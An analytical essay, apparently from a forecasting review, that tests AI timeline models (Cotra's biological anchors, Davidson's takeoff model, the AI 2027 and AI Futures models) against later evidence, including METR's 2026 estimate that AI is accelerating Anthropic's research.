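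Many XPT forecasters started from current costs and added a modest multiplier. Their median forecasts were that the largest run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and that this cost would double every 8.4 years afterwards. By Epoch's estimates, a run had already cost more than $35 million in 2023, although the most expensive run known at that point cost less than a tenth of the $1 billion Cotra had forecast for 2025. In 2022 she had become less confident that anyone would spend that much by then.

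Alexander gives Cotra credit for more or less predicting the boom in data centres. She deserves it for the direction, but spending has since grown much faster than the doubling every two years in her model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. These figures cover all of a company's computing, including experiments and serving customers, while Cotra's model concerns the cost of a single training run, which can grow more slowly.

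### Better algorithms

Cotra's largest mistake was about algorithms. She warned that she had done "very little research" on the subject and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the forecast.

Her main source was the image-recognition study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which Davidson also used. It found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months, or a gain in efficiency of about 1.7x a year. Linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, followed a similar trend, with the compute needed halving every 13 months over 21 years.

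Cotra then slowed the rate to one halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, or about 1.3x a year. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark, but not for a transformative system that does not exist yet. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

This reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the large savings on the easy task of matching a 2012 image classifier, but there was much more left to find at the frontier.

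Later estimates are far higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several for language models. Epoch found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated around 3x in 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4x. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about 6x a year.

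*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests a much higher rate for the yearly fall in compute needed to match an existing capability. Combined with compute growing at 3.6x a year, a 60x annual gain would have closed a gap of 12 orders of magnitude in about five years. Transformative AI had not arrived by late 2026, so either Cotra's anchors are much too low or, as seems more likely, catching up is far easier than advancing the frontier.

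Measurement has also become harder because recent models can use extra compute to reason while they answer. If a model improves this way, an estimate based only on training compute will count the improvement as better training algorithms.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.32x a year | 1.18x | 1.32x |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Above $35 million by 2023 |
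| Growth in spending after 2025 | 1.4x a year | 1.1x | 3x to 4x, for two companies' total compute |
| Algorithmic gain | 1.2x to 1.4x a year | 1.5x | About 3x to 6x |

### The year the lines cross

With Cotra's original inputs, $1 billion buys 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025. Five years of algorithmic progress at 1.3x a year multiply this by 3.7, so effective compute is 1.5×10^27. It then grows 2.4x a year, the product of growth in spending (1.41x), hardware price-performance (1.32x) and algorithmic efficiency (1.3x). The medium-horizon anchor requires about 20 million times more, which would take 19 years at that rate. But spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042, which slows growth to 1.8x a year, so effective compute reaches the anchor in 2045.

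The weights in the table of anchors add up to a cumulative probability of 35% after the genome anchor and 65% after the medium-horizon anchor, so the median should fall near the medium-horizon date. Cotra's full calculation, which spreads each anchor over many orders of magnitude, puts the median around 2050.

Retrospectives disagree about the growth rate in these older models. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve 3.6x a year, but others put the figure at about 2.5x. Cotra's inputs determine the rate in her model. Spending grows 2.9x a year from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, which makes effective compute grow about 5x a year. Effective compute then grows 2.4x a year until about 2042 and 1.8x a year afterwards.

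So 2.5x is a fair summary of most of her forecast period. Elsewhere in his article, Alexander gives 3.6x as Epoch's estimate of how fast physical compute actually grew, so he seems to have copied the wrong number.

The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. The largest training runs around 2020 used 10^23 FLOP, 12 orders of magnitude below 10^35, which is near the middle of Cotra's range. The number of years needed to close that gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor. Starting in 2020, growth of 2.5x a year closes it in 30 years (2050), 3.6x in 22 years (2042), and about 11x in 12 years (2032). The 3.6x rate is Epoch's figure for physical compute, and the 11x rate multiplies it by 3x for algorithms.

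The next table changes one input at a time and shows when the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
| A dollar buys ten times as much compute | 2041 |
| Algorithms improve 1.7x a year, as in the image study | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year | 2032 |
| The requirement is ten times higher | 2049 |
| Compute prices stop falling after 2025 | 2064 |

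Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone moves the date by 13 years, more than cutting the compute requirement a hundredfold would. Half of that shift comes from undoing Cotra's adjustment and using the study's own rate. John Crox got a similar result, AGI around 2030, when he put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's later model of AI takeoff.

### Whether training runs were smaller than people thought

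These corrections rely on outsiders' estimates of how much compute companies used. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP. He concluded that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

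If outsiders had overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, growth rates would not change, so the overestimates matter only if they have become larger over time. For illustration, suppose the largest runs grew from AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP in 2019 to 10^26 in 2026. That is a factor of 1,000 in seven years, or 2.7x a year instead of 3.6x. The true rate would be somewhat higher if other companies have trained larger models than Anthropic did.

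The effect on the product then depends on how the forecaster estimated the algorithmic gain. If they took it to be whatever part of the total improvement was not due to compute, the total stays the same and only the split changes. To keep the total at 10.7x a year with compute growing 2.7x, algorithms must have improved 4x, which matches Amodei's guess.

If they measured the gain some other way, the product changes. Epoch's 3x would give 8x a year, and the 6x from Ho and colleagues would give 16x. At those rates, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would close in 13 and 10 years respectively, compared with 12 years at 10.7x. Kaplan's figures therefore move the date by only a year or two either way, because an error in one factor partly offsets an error in the other. Multiplying the highest estimate of each factor, 3.6x and 6x, would be a mistake, because the resulting 22x a year probably counts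 some of the same progress twice.

The split still matters for predicting how long growth will last. Budgets eventually limit spending on compute, while algorithmic progress depends on researchers, the experiments they can run, and increasingly on AI itself. If most progress has come from algorithms, a limit on spending would slow future progress less than Cotra's model implies.

Kaplan's figure also allows a rough comparison with Cotra's forecast for 2026. Her inputs imply that the largest run that year would use about 7×10^26 physical FLOP, or 3.6×10^27 effective FLOP. After six years of algorithmic gains, a run of 10^26 physical FLOP is equivalent to 7×10^28 effective FLOP if efficiency improves 3x a year, or 5×10^30 if it improves 6x a year. That is 20 to 1,300 times her forecast, or between three and eight years ahead of it at her growth rate.

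Effective compute has therefore passed the lifetime anchor's median, and on the higher estimate it has nearly reached the short-horizon anchor's median. Since transformative AI has not arrived, the lifetime anchor looks wrong. Effective compute is still about four to six orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon anchor. That gap would close between 2036 and 2041 if growth slowed to Cotra's 2.4x a year, or between 2030 and 2032 at 10.7x a year. So most of the difference between her date and a corrected one comes from expecting fast growth to continue, and her critics cannot yet prove that it will.

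### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known criticism of Cotra's method in a 2021 essay on biological anchors, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the compute a brain or evolution used is a poor guide to how much an engineer needs, because the engineer would be doing something different. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods needed until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would have decades to find better ones, so the forecast date should be earlier.

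Yudkowsky gave few numbers, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) notes that he once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. He has been right so far about the direction of the error. Alexander thinks he was wrong about the reason, since no new paradigm replaced deep learning and progress stayed smooth enough to measure. Yudkowsky's argument allowed for that, because it required only one of two things to happen, and one was existing methods succeeding early.

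A 2026 reply, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, argues that the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted did happen. Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the improvement came from letting models reason for longer while answering. A commenter on the post objects that longer reasoning gave about two years of progress almost for free but soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs indefinitely.

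Both may be right, and the disagreement shows a weakness in the idea of effective compute. Forecasters can classify nearly any improvement as algorithmic progress, including one that would have counted as a new paradigm if someone had named it in advance. This makes the model hard to refute and its algorithmic input hard to predict.

The same post objects to how Cotra combined the anchors. Averaging helps when several methods are noisy measurements of one quantity, but her anchors are rival theories. The post argues that the computation done by individual worms clearly has no bearing on how humans evolved, so an anchor made up mostly of that computation should have cast doubt on the process that generated the others. It also rejects the defence in Alexander's article that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and that keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the answer.

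Alexander is right about the arithmetic, since the medium-horizon anchor alone gives a date of 2045. But this doesn't answer the objection, because that anchor also depends on guesses about brain computation and the length of training examples. Events show at most that its estimate of 3×10^34 FLOP is not obviously too low or too high.

### Objections to the inputs

Other critics accepted the structure of the model but questioned its inputs. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole report amounted to assuming that Moore's law, the long trend of cheaper computing, would continue. If it does, even a very wasteful method eventually becomes affordable. Alexander saw no reason to give this assumption more attention than any other background condition.

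The objection has more merit than he allows. Once spending hits its ceiling, falling prices account for half of the growth in Cotra's effective compute, and if prices stop falling in 2025, the medium-horizon date is delayed by 19 years. But when growth is 10.7x a year, falling prices account for only about 12% of it. The objection was therefore strong against her forecast for the second half of the century but has turned out to matter little for the 2020s.

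Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that readers should not put much trust in a forecast of algorithmic progress based on one paper about image classifiers. This was the better criticism, because that forecast turned out to be the least accurate input.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra when he wrote *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed. He also argued that her model was overconfident because it treated price and algorithmic progress as fixed values. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* criticises her treatment of spending for the same reason.

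If compute grows 2.5x a year, an error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by two and a half years. A gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 47 years to close if compute grows 1.8x a year, but 12 years if it grows 10x a year. Cotra's distribution over the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude and looks extremely cautious, but it leaves out uncertainty about growth, which has mattered most. Her model gave only an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030. In December 2023, Hobbhahn moved his own median to 2030 or earlier.

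### Bounding the date instead of pinpointing it

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of these criticisms but still thought the report useful. He thought nobody would build transformative AI the way the model describes, with one enormous run of trial and error on long tasks, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature.

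He used it to judge which probabilities a reasonable person could hold. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and could sympathise with estimates of 40% to 50% but not with anything higher. He put the chance by 2060 at 50%, with a reasonable range of 25% to 75%. He put the chance by 2100 at two in three, and thought anything from one in three to 90% was defensible.

This defence works much better for late dates than for early ones. If developers can afford as much compute as evolution used, and have had decades to solve the other problems, it is hard to explain why transformative AI has not arrived. Faster algorithms strengthen that argument. But the model doesn't rule out a system that needs less compute than the lower anchors suggest, or effective compute that grows 10x a year.

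Karnofsky's ceiling of 50% for 2036 therefore rested on his judgement that too many uncertain developments had to happen within 15 years. With Epoch's growth rates in the model, the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable around 2032, so an estimate above 50% is now easy to defend, while his floor of 10% has held up much better.

### Whether splitting helped

The date of transformative AI is very hard to estimate directly, so it was a good candidate for splitting into parts under MacGregor and Armstrong's conditions. The trend in compute prices was predictable and spending was roughly predictable, but the compute requirement is hardly easier to estimate than the date itself. Algorithmic progress could have been measured better, but almost nobody had tried by 2020.

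The errors in the parts were also far from independent. Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, the amount of compute a dollar buys, and how fast spending would begin to grow after 2025, and all three errors pushed her date later. Her assumed $1 billion training run probably pushed it earlier, since a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $250 million even at her original 2025 price. That offset some of the error in the price of compute but nowhere near all of the error in algorithms.

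Errors in forecasts of algorithmic progress and spending are correlated partly because progress affects spending. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that companies invest more when better algorithms make each dollar of compute more productive. Someone who underestimates algorithmic progress will therefore tend to underestimate spending too. Multiplying separate forecasts of the two leaves out this link.

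The forecaster's outlook may be another source. Cotra chose the conservative option at several points, and Karnofsky admits to a similar preference in his summary of her report. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure largely settled the 2050s date in advance, and that assuming faster algorithmic progress would have led to changes elsewhere in the model to keep the answer respectable. As evidence, the commenter points out that Cotra later shortened her timelines through about five changes, none of which was a straightforward increase in algorithmic progress. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), which contains that revision, moved her median to 2040.

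Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom with this input, because only one usable study existed and even rounding its figure up would have left her date far too late. His account explains the algorithmic error better than the commenter's suspicion does, since the study's own figure of 1.7x a year gives 2038 for the medium-horizon anchor, still six years later than 3x does. But the suspicion doesn't require dishonesty, and it would explain why the smaller choices leaned the same way. Outsiders can't tell how much of the lean came from each cause.

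Cotra published a spreadsheet in which readers could change every input, but this improves a forecast only if the values they try include the correct one. The XPT superforecasters were more optimistic about algorithmic progress than she was, yet their estimate of 1.5x a year was still too low.

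## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's 2020 model, algorithms improve at a fixed rate no matter how capable AI becomes. But AI systems now do a growing share of the work of improving algorithms, so better AI could speed up the research that leads to the next AI, which would speed up research further. To include this feedback loop, forecasters have to estimate how much AI helps researchers and how quickly good ideas run out, both of which are harder to measure than chip prices.

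### How the loop works

Economists often describe research with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which more research brings more progress but each advance makes the next one harder to find. The balance between these effects is captured by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research done each month doubles. But each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

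| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

*Time for software efficiency to double when AI does all the research, if the first doubling takes a year.*

If r is above 1, progress accelerates without any new chips, which forecasters call a software-only singularity. With an r of 2, doubling times shrink so fast that the equation gives infinite efficiency after 41 months, so some limit missing from the equation would have to stop the acceleration. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research.

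*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* describes two things besides diminishing returns that could slow the acceleration. Developers may have to retrain a model from scratch to use new algorithms, and the experiments that find those algorithms may need a lot of computing power. It treats none of the three as decisive.

People also limit the speed of research while they still do part of the work. If a project needs ten equally long tasks, AI that does five of them instantly only doubles its speed, while AI that does nine instantly makes it ten times faster. Most of the gain therefore comes late, which makes it hard to extrapolate from early measurements.

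### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson added the loop to a compute model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long takeoff would last, defining it as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought that a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5% of tasks, and that AI able to do 50% might already be nearly transformative. Automating 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year, because the world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of that pays for labour.

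He then estimated how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task, compared with AI that can do a fifth of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude more, or 10,000 times as much, but he found anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. His evidence was weak and included how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

He expected that, without help from AI, effective compute in the largest training run would at first grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Growth would slow to 0.4 once developers could no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips used for one run. At an average of 0.5 a year, effective compute would take eight years to grow by four orders of magnitude.

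| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Four orders of magnitude at 0.5 a year | 8 years |
| Full model without automation by AI | 12 years |
| Full model with automation by AI | 5 years |
| Median of simulations that vary every uncertain input | 3 years |

The full model takes 12 years without automation because Davidson modelled human research and investment in more detail and added bottlenecks that the simple division leaves out. The loop therefore shortens the time from 12 years to five, a larger drop than a comparison with the eight-year figure suggests. In his model, AI speeds up hardware research and the wider economy as well as software research, and plentiful automated work can partly make up for tasks that AI can't do.

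The simulations give a shorter median for two reasons. If AGI turns out to need little compute, the gap between 20% and 100% can't be very large. AI research may also be easier to automate than other work, in which case AI would already be speeding up AI research when takeoff began. The middle 80% of simulations ran from about ten months to 12.5 years. Davidson's own estimate has the same three-year median but a wider middle 80%, from about four months to 20 years, partly because the model leaves out delays in training and deploying AI.

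Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, against 2053 when he used Cotra's framework with the same distribution of compute requirements. The feedback loop from AI speeding up AI research accounts for only part of the difference, because Davidson also allowed developers to spend more on the largest training run and to reach full automation sooner by using enormous amounts of compute to run AI systems rather than train them.

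### Rerunning the model with newer numbers

By 2025, two of the inputs to Davidson's model were out of date, and John Crox replaced both. Effective compute grew about 2.5x a year in the public version of the model, while Epoch AI's measurements implied about 12x, with physical compute growing 4x to 5x a year and algorithms improving about 3x.

Crox also re-estimated how much compute full automation would need. In Davidson's model, going from AI that automates 1% of tasks to AI that automates all of them takes six orders of magnitude more compute, two of them to reach 20%. Crox guessed that the best systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. That places them about 0.6 orders of magnitude into the range, with 5.4 remaining. Full automation would then need around 2×10^32 FLOP instead of Davidson's 10^36.

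| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of what 2024 systems could automate | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The two changes save roughly six and eight years separately but only about 12 together, because a lower requirement saves less time when compute is growing quickly. Crox's headline forecast of about 2030 averages three scenarios, in which he assumed that compute and algorithms would grow more slowly as training runs became too expensive. The aggressive scenario gave 2026, which has nearly ended without full automation, the central one gave 2027 to 2028, and the conservative one gave 2035.

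The 2.5% figure matters less than it seems to, though it looks like the weakest input because Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was possible. Using 1% instead of 10% raises the requirement about 35-fold, and growth of 12x a year covers that in under a year and a half.

The loop also contributes surprisingly little to Crox's date. If effective compute grows 12x a year from 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2024, it reaches 2×10^32 in late 2029 with no help from AI. The model with both changes gives late 2028, so everything else in it, including the loop, brings the date forward by about a year. When ordinary growth is this fast, AI has less time to speed up research before the gap closes. Crox even left the early part of the loop out of his three scenarios, because he calculated them in spreadsheets, not the model.

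### How one curve drove the AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project built a different kind of model for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario, to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This milestone is similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat more demanding. One of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, starting from 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

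The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a steady doubling time and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They then sped up the resulting forecast to account for AI's help with research.

A pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the code behind the accelerating version and wrote out the equation that the project had described only in words. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the 10% reduction, then after t months:

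horizon = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The bracket reaches zero at t = T₀/α, and the horizon becomes infinite. With the project's numbers, this happens after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

The next table shows how much this matters. It uses the requirements of the project's main forecasters, 1.5 months of work for one and ten years for Eli Lifland. A Reddit user tried the absurd 15-nanosecond start as a test.

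| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 44 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 72 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 205 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 233 months | 45 months |

*Waiting times before any allowance for AI's help with research, counting a working year as 1,728 hours.*

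Starting from an absurd 15 nanoseconds delays arrival by more than 13 years with steady doubling, but by at most 16 months on the accelerating curve. When the Reddit user ran the full simulation from that start, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. So the data affected the overall forecast through the runs with steady doubling, but had almost no influence on the runs that gave the early dates people noticed.

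titotal accepted that someone could defend the curve as an approximation over a few years, but wanted evidence for it. The curve implies, for instance, that doubling the horizon from one month to two takes about 40% less time than doubling it from one day to two. The project thought long tasks might work this way because they need few extra skills. titotal doubted it, since AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

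Companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, which made successive public models look closer together than they really were. The public trend therefore overstated the speed of progress. The project made another mistake by taking the shorter delays as support for acceleration.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He disagreed with much of it on method, but agreed to drop the argument about release delays and to make several other changes to the write-up. The original version used exactly 10% in every accelerating run, and his June 2025 revision treated that number as uncertain. The project also published a reply, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied after the revision.

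Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. Its median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, and he moved his own to 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had found. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, he wrote that 2030 looked closer to the truth. By November he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone would normally come after the superhuman coder, which suggested that even the model's date was too late.

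### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025 the project published a replacement, the AI Futures Model, which divides the loop into three stages. AI first takes over coding, which lets researchers build and run experiments faster. It then takes over "research taste", the project's term for research judgement, including deciding which experiments are worth running. In the last stage AI does both, and progress accelerates if AI's research ability grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

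The model tracks progress in effective compute, so the forecaster has to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The December version set this level from time horizons, and by August the project had two more ways to set it.

The project's preferred method uses coding uplift. The forecaster enters today's uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates when AI alone could do the full range of coding tasks. The model assumes that the share of tasks AI can do follows an S-curve. The modellers set the curve to level off above 100%, because with a ceiling of exactly 100% people would always have some coding left to do.

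The revenue method uses the past relationship between the leading AI company's revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have, and converts that into a capability level. This is the most indirect of the three methods, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to customers. The modellers assumed revenue was then growing 5x to 7x a year. Anthropic's had been growing 10x a year, but they expected that to slow.

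Each forecaster weighted the three methods, with uplift getting the most weight, and then adjusted the result for things the model leaves out.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

*Forecasts for the Automated Coder that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026.*

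All three used the same model, yet their medians are more than two years apart and their 90% dates span four decades. The differences come partly from their inputs and partly from their adjustments to the model's results. Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%.

Kokotajlo guessed the inputs without calculating the results, and the three methods gave him almost the same date. He took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the methods share a forecast of effective compute, so a mistake in it would move all three dates together. Lifland had also seen the results of a simpler version before he chose his uplift inputs, and the project's members admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views.

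### The November 2026 surprise

METR soon gathered evidence that could test the model. Over 11 weeks ending on 29 October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

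Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Unreleased models pushed the estimate up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a figure published shortly before, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7.

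*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

That 80% is the most important number for the feedback loop and the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, details on bottlenecks and reasons for crediting AI with most of the gain. Even full access would not have settled the question, since much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but acknowledged that it could later lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

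Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI, roughly by adding 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, to 1. The same calculation gives about 1.3x if the total speed-up is 1.4x, and 2.4x if it is 2.8x.

Under three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the project's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. Its log score of about −3.2 is poor, but METR's estimate is uncertain, and if the true figure were 1.3x, the model would have missed by much less. Other forecasters had also been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, who had advised the project on its inputs, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026.

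A 1.7x speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra worked through the steps for a doubling:

1. If AI speeds up only the algorithms and not the supply of chips, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the growth of effective compute. If algorithms normally provide half of the growth, they must improve three times as fast, and if they provide two thirds, 2.5 times.
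2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a 3x speed-up in algorithms needs 9x the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra put the range at 4x to 9x.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace after several months therefore takes still more labour, perhaps 10x.

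Anthropic staff reported an uplift of about 12x from internal models, which is close to the last figure. But the labour estimate is the square of the algorithms estimate, so an error of 1.5x in the algorithms estimate becomes an error of 2.25x in the labour estimate. Repeating the first two steps for a speed-up of 1.7x gives a labour speed-up of about 4x to 6x. If algorithms normally provide 80% of the growth, which is one reading of Kaplan's remark that they have dominated recent progress, the labour speed-up is about 3.5x.

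The simple uplift extrapolation would also have been too low. Kokotajlo's August inputs were a 2x uplift and a gain above 1x that doubled every five months, which gives about 2.5x for November. The complicated model and the simple one started from the same low estimate of how much AI was already helping, so the miss is evidence against that estimate more than against modelling the feedback loop.

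Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. Cotra judged from the evidence that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

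### New dates after the surprise

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, the project recalculated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Includes further speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 | No |
| Uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 | No |
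| Share of Anthropic's research tasks automated | Late 2027 | No |
| Self-reported uplift | Mid 2028 | No |
| Davidson's simple model of the loop | Sometime in 2027 | Yes |
| AI Futures Model, reweighted | February 2027 | Yes |

*Median or central dates from Lifland and colleagues. Davidson's date assumes a software-only singularity.*

The reweighted forecast comes from running the model many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. This is an ordinary use of Bayes' rule, but it assumes that the model's structure is right and only the inputs were wrong. That assumption deserves less trust when so few runs fit the evidence. The surviving runs are also unusual in that AI's research judgement typically already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026.

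The result also depends on how much of the past the runs have to match. When the project required a 1.2x speed-up in May as well as 1.7x in November, the dates moved later. Those two values mean that the gain above 1x doubled about every 3.3 months, but runs chosen only for their November value tended to grow even faster. The February 2027 date therefore rests partly on faster growth than the forecasters' own estimate for May implies, and the later dates in 2027 look like the better summary.

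The project has reached no strong conclusion about why its model gave the November figure such a low probability. It listed possible errors in the model's inputs and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary. Until the cause is known, nobody can tell whether the reweighting corrected the mistake or left it in the new forecast.

### What the extra detail adds and costs

Most simple extrapolations leave out further acceleration. The AI Futures Model includes it and can therefore also forecast what happens after AI takes over research, when a trend fitted to the past is least reliable. In August the modellers added the leading AI model's training run to the simulation, partly to estimate what would happen if governments or companies reduced the compute available for AI development.

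That change also shows the drawback, because it corrected an omission. The earlier version let new algorithms improve AI without allowing time to train a model that used them, which made very fast takeoffs look too likely. Another simplification assumed AI was not yet contributing to current progress, which made the forecast dates too early. Both mistakes were hard to see from outside, and Lifland expected there might be more like them.

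A detailed model also depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. One is how fast AI's research judgement improves as effective compute grows. Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale in August after seeing early results from an evaluation, while Halstead used 2.69 and Kokotajlo 3. Another is how much more a top researcher's judgement is worth than a typical researcher's, which Lifland raised from 3.7x to 4x. The model doesn't include training data as a separate input, though Lifland thought a shortage of it could delay progress.

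The simple version predicts the date of the Automated Coder nearly as well as the full model. If AI was speeding up coding 5x in November 2026, and the gain keeps doubling every five months, the speedup reaches 20x in about October 2027. Anyone who doubts the 5x figure can replace it and see how the date changes. The full model is worth the extra complexity for estimating how quickly AI would go from automating coding to outperforming experts at nearly everything, because no measured trend covers that period.

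## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

The AI Futures Model is less than a year old, so it has almost no track record. But forecasters have used models, trends and expert opinion to predict other technologies since the 1960s, and many of the dates they predicted have passed.

### Accuracy by method

Analysts at the company now called BryceTech made the largest comparison of forecasting methods, originally for the US Department of Defense. They searched old documents for forecasts specific enough to check, then looked up whether and when each predicted event had happened. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, so an event forecast ten years ahead could come three years early or late.

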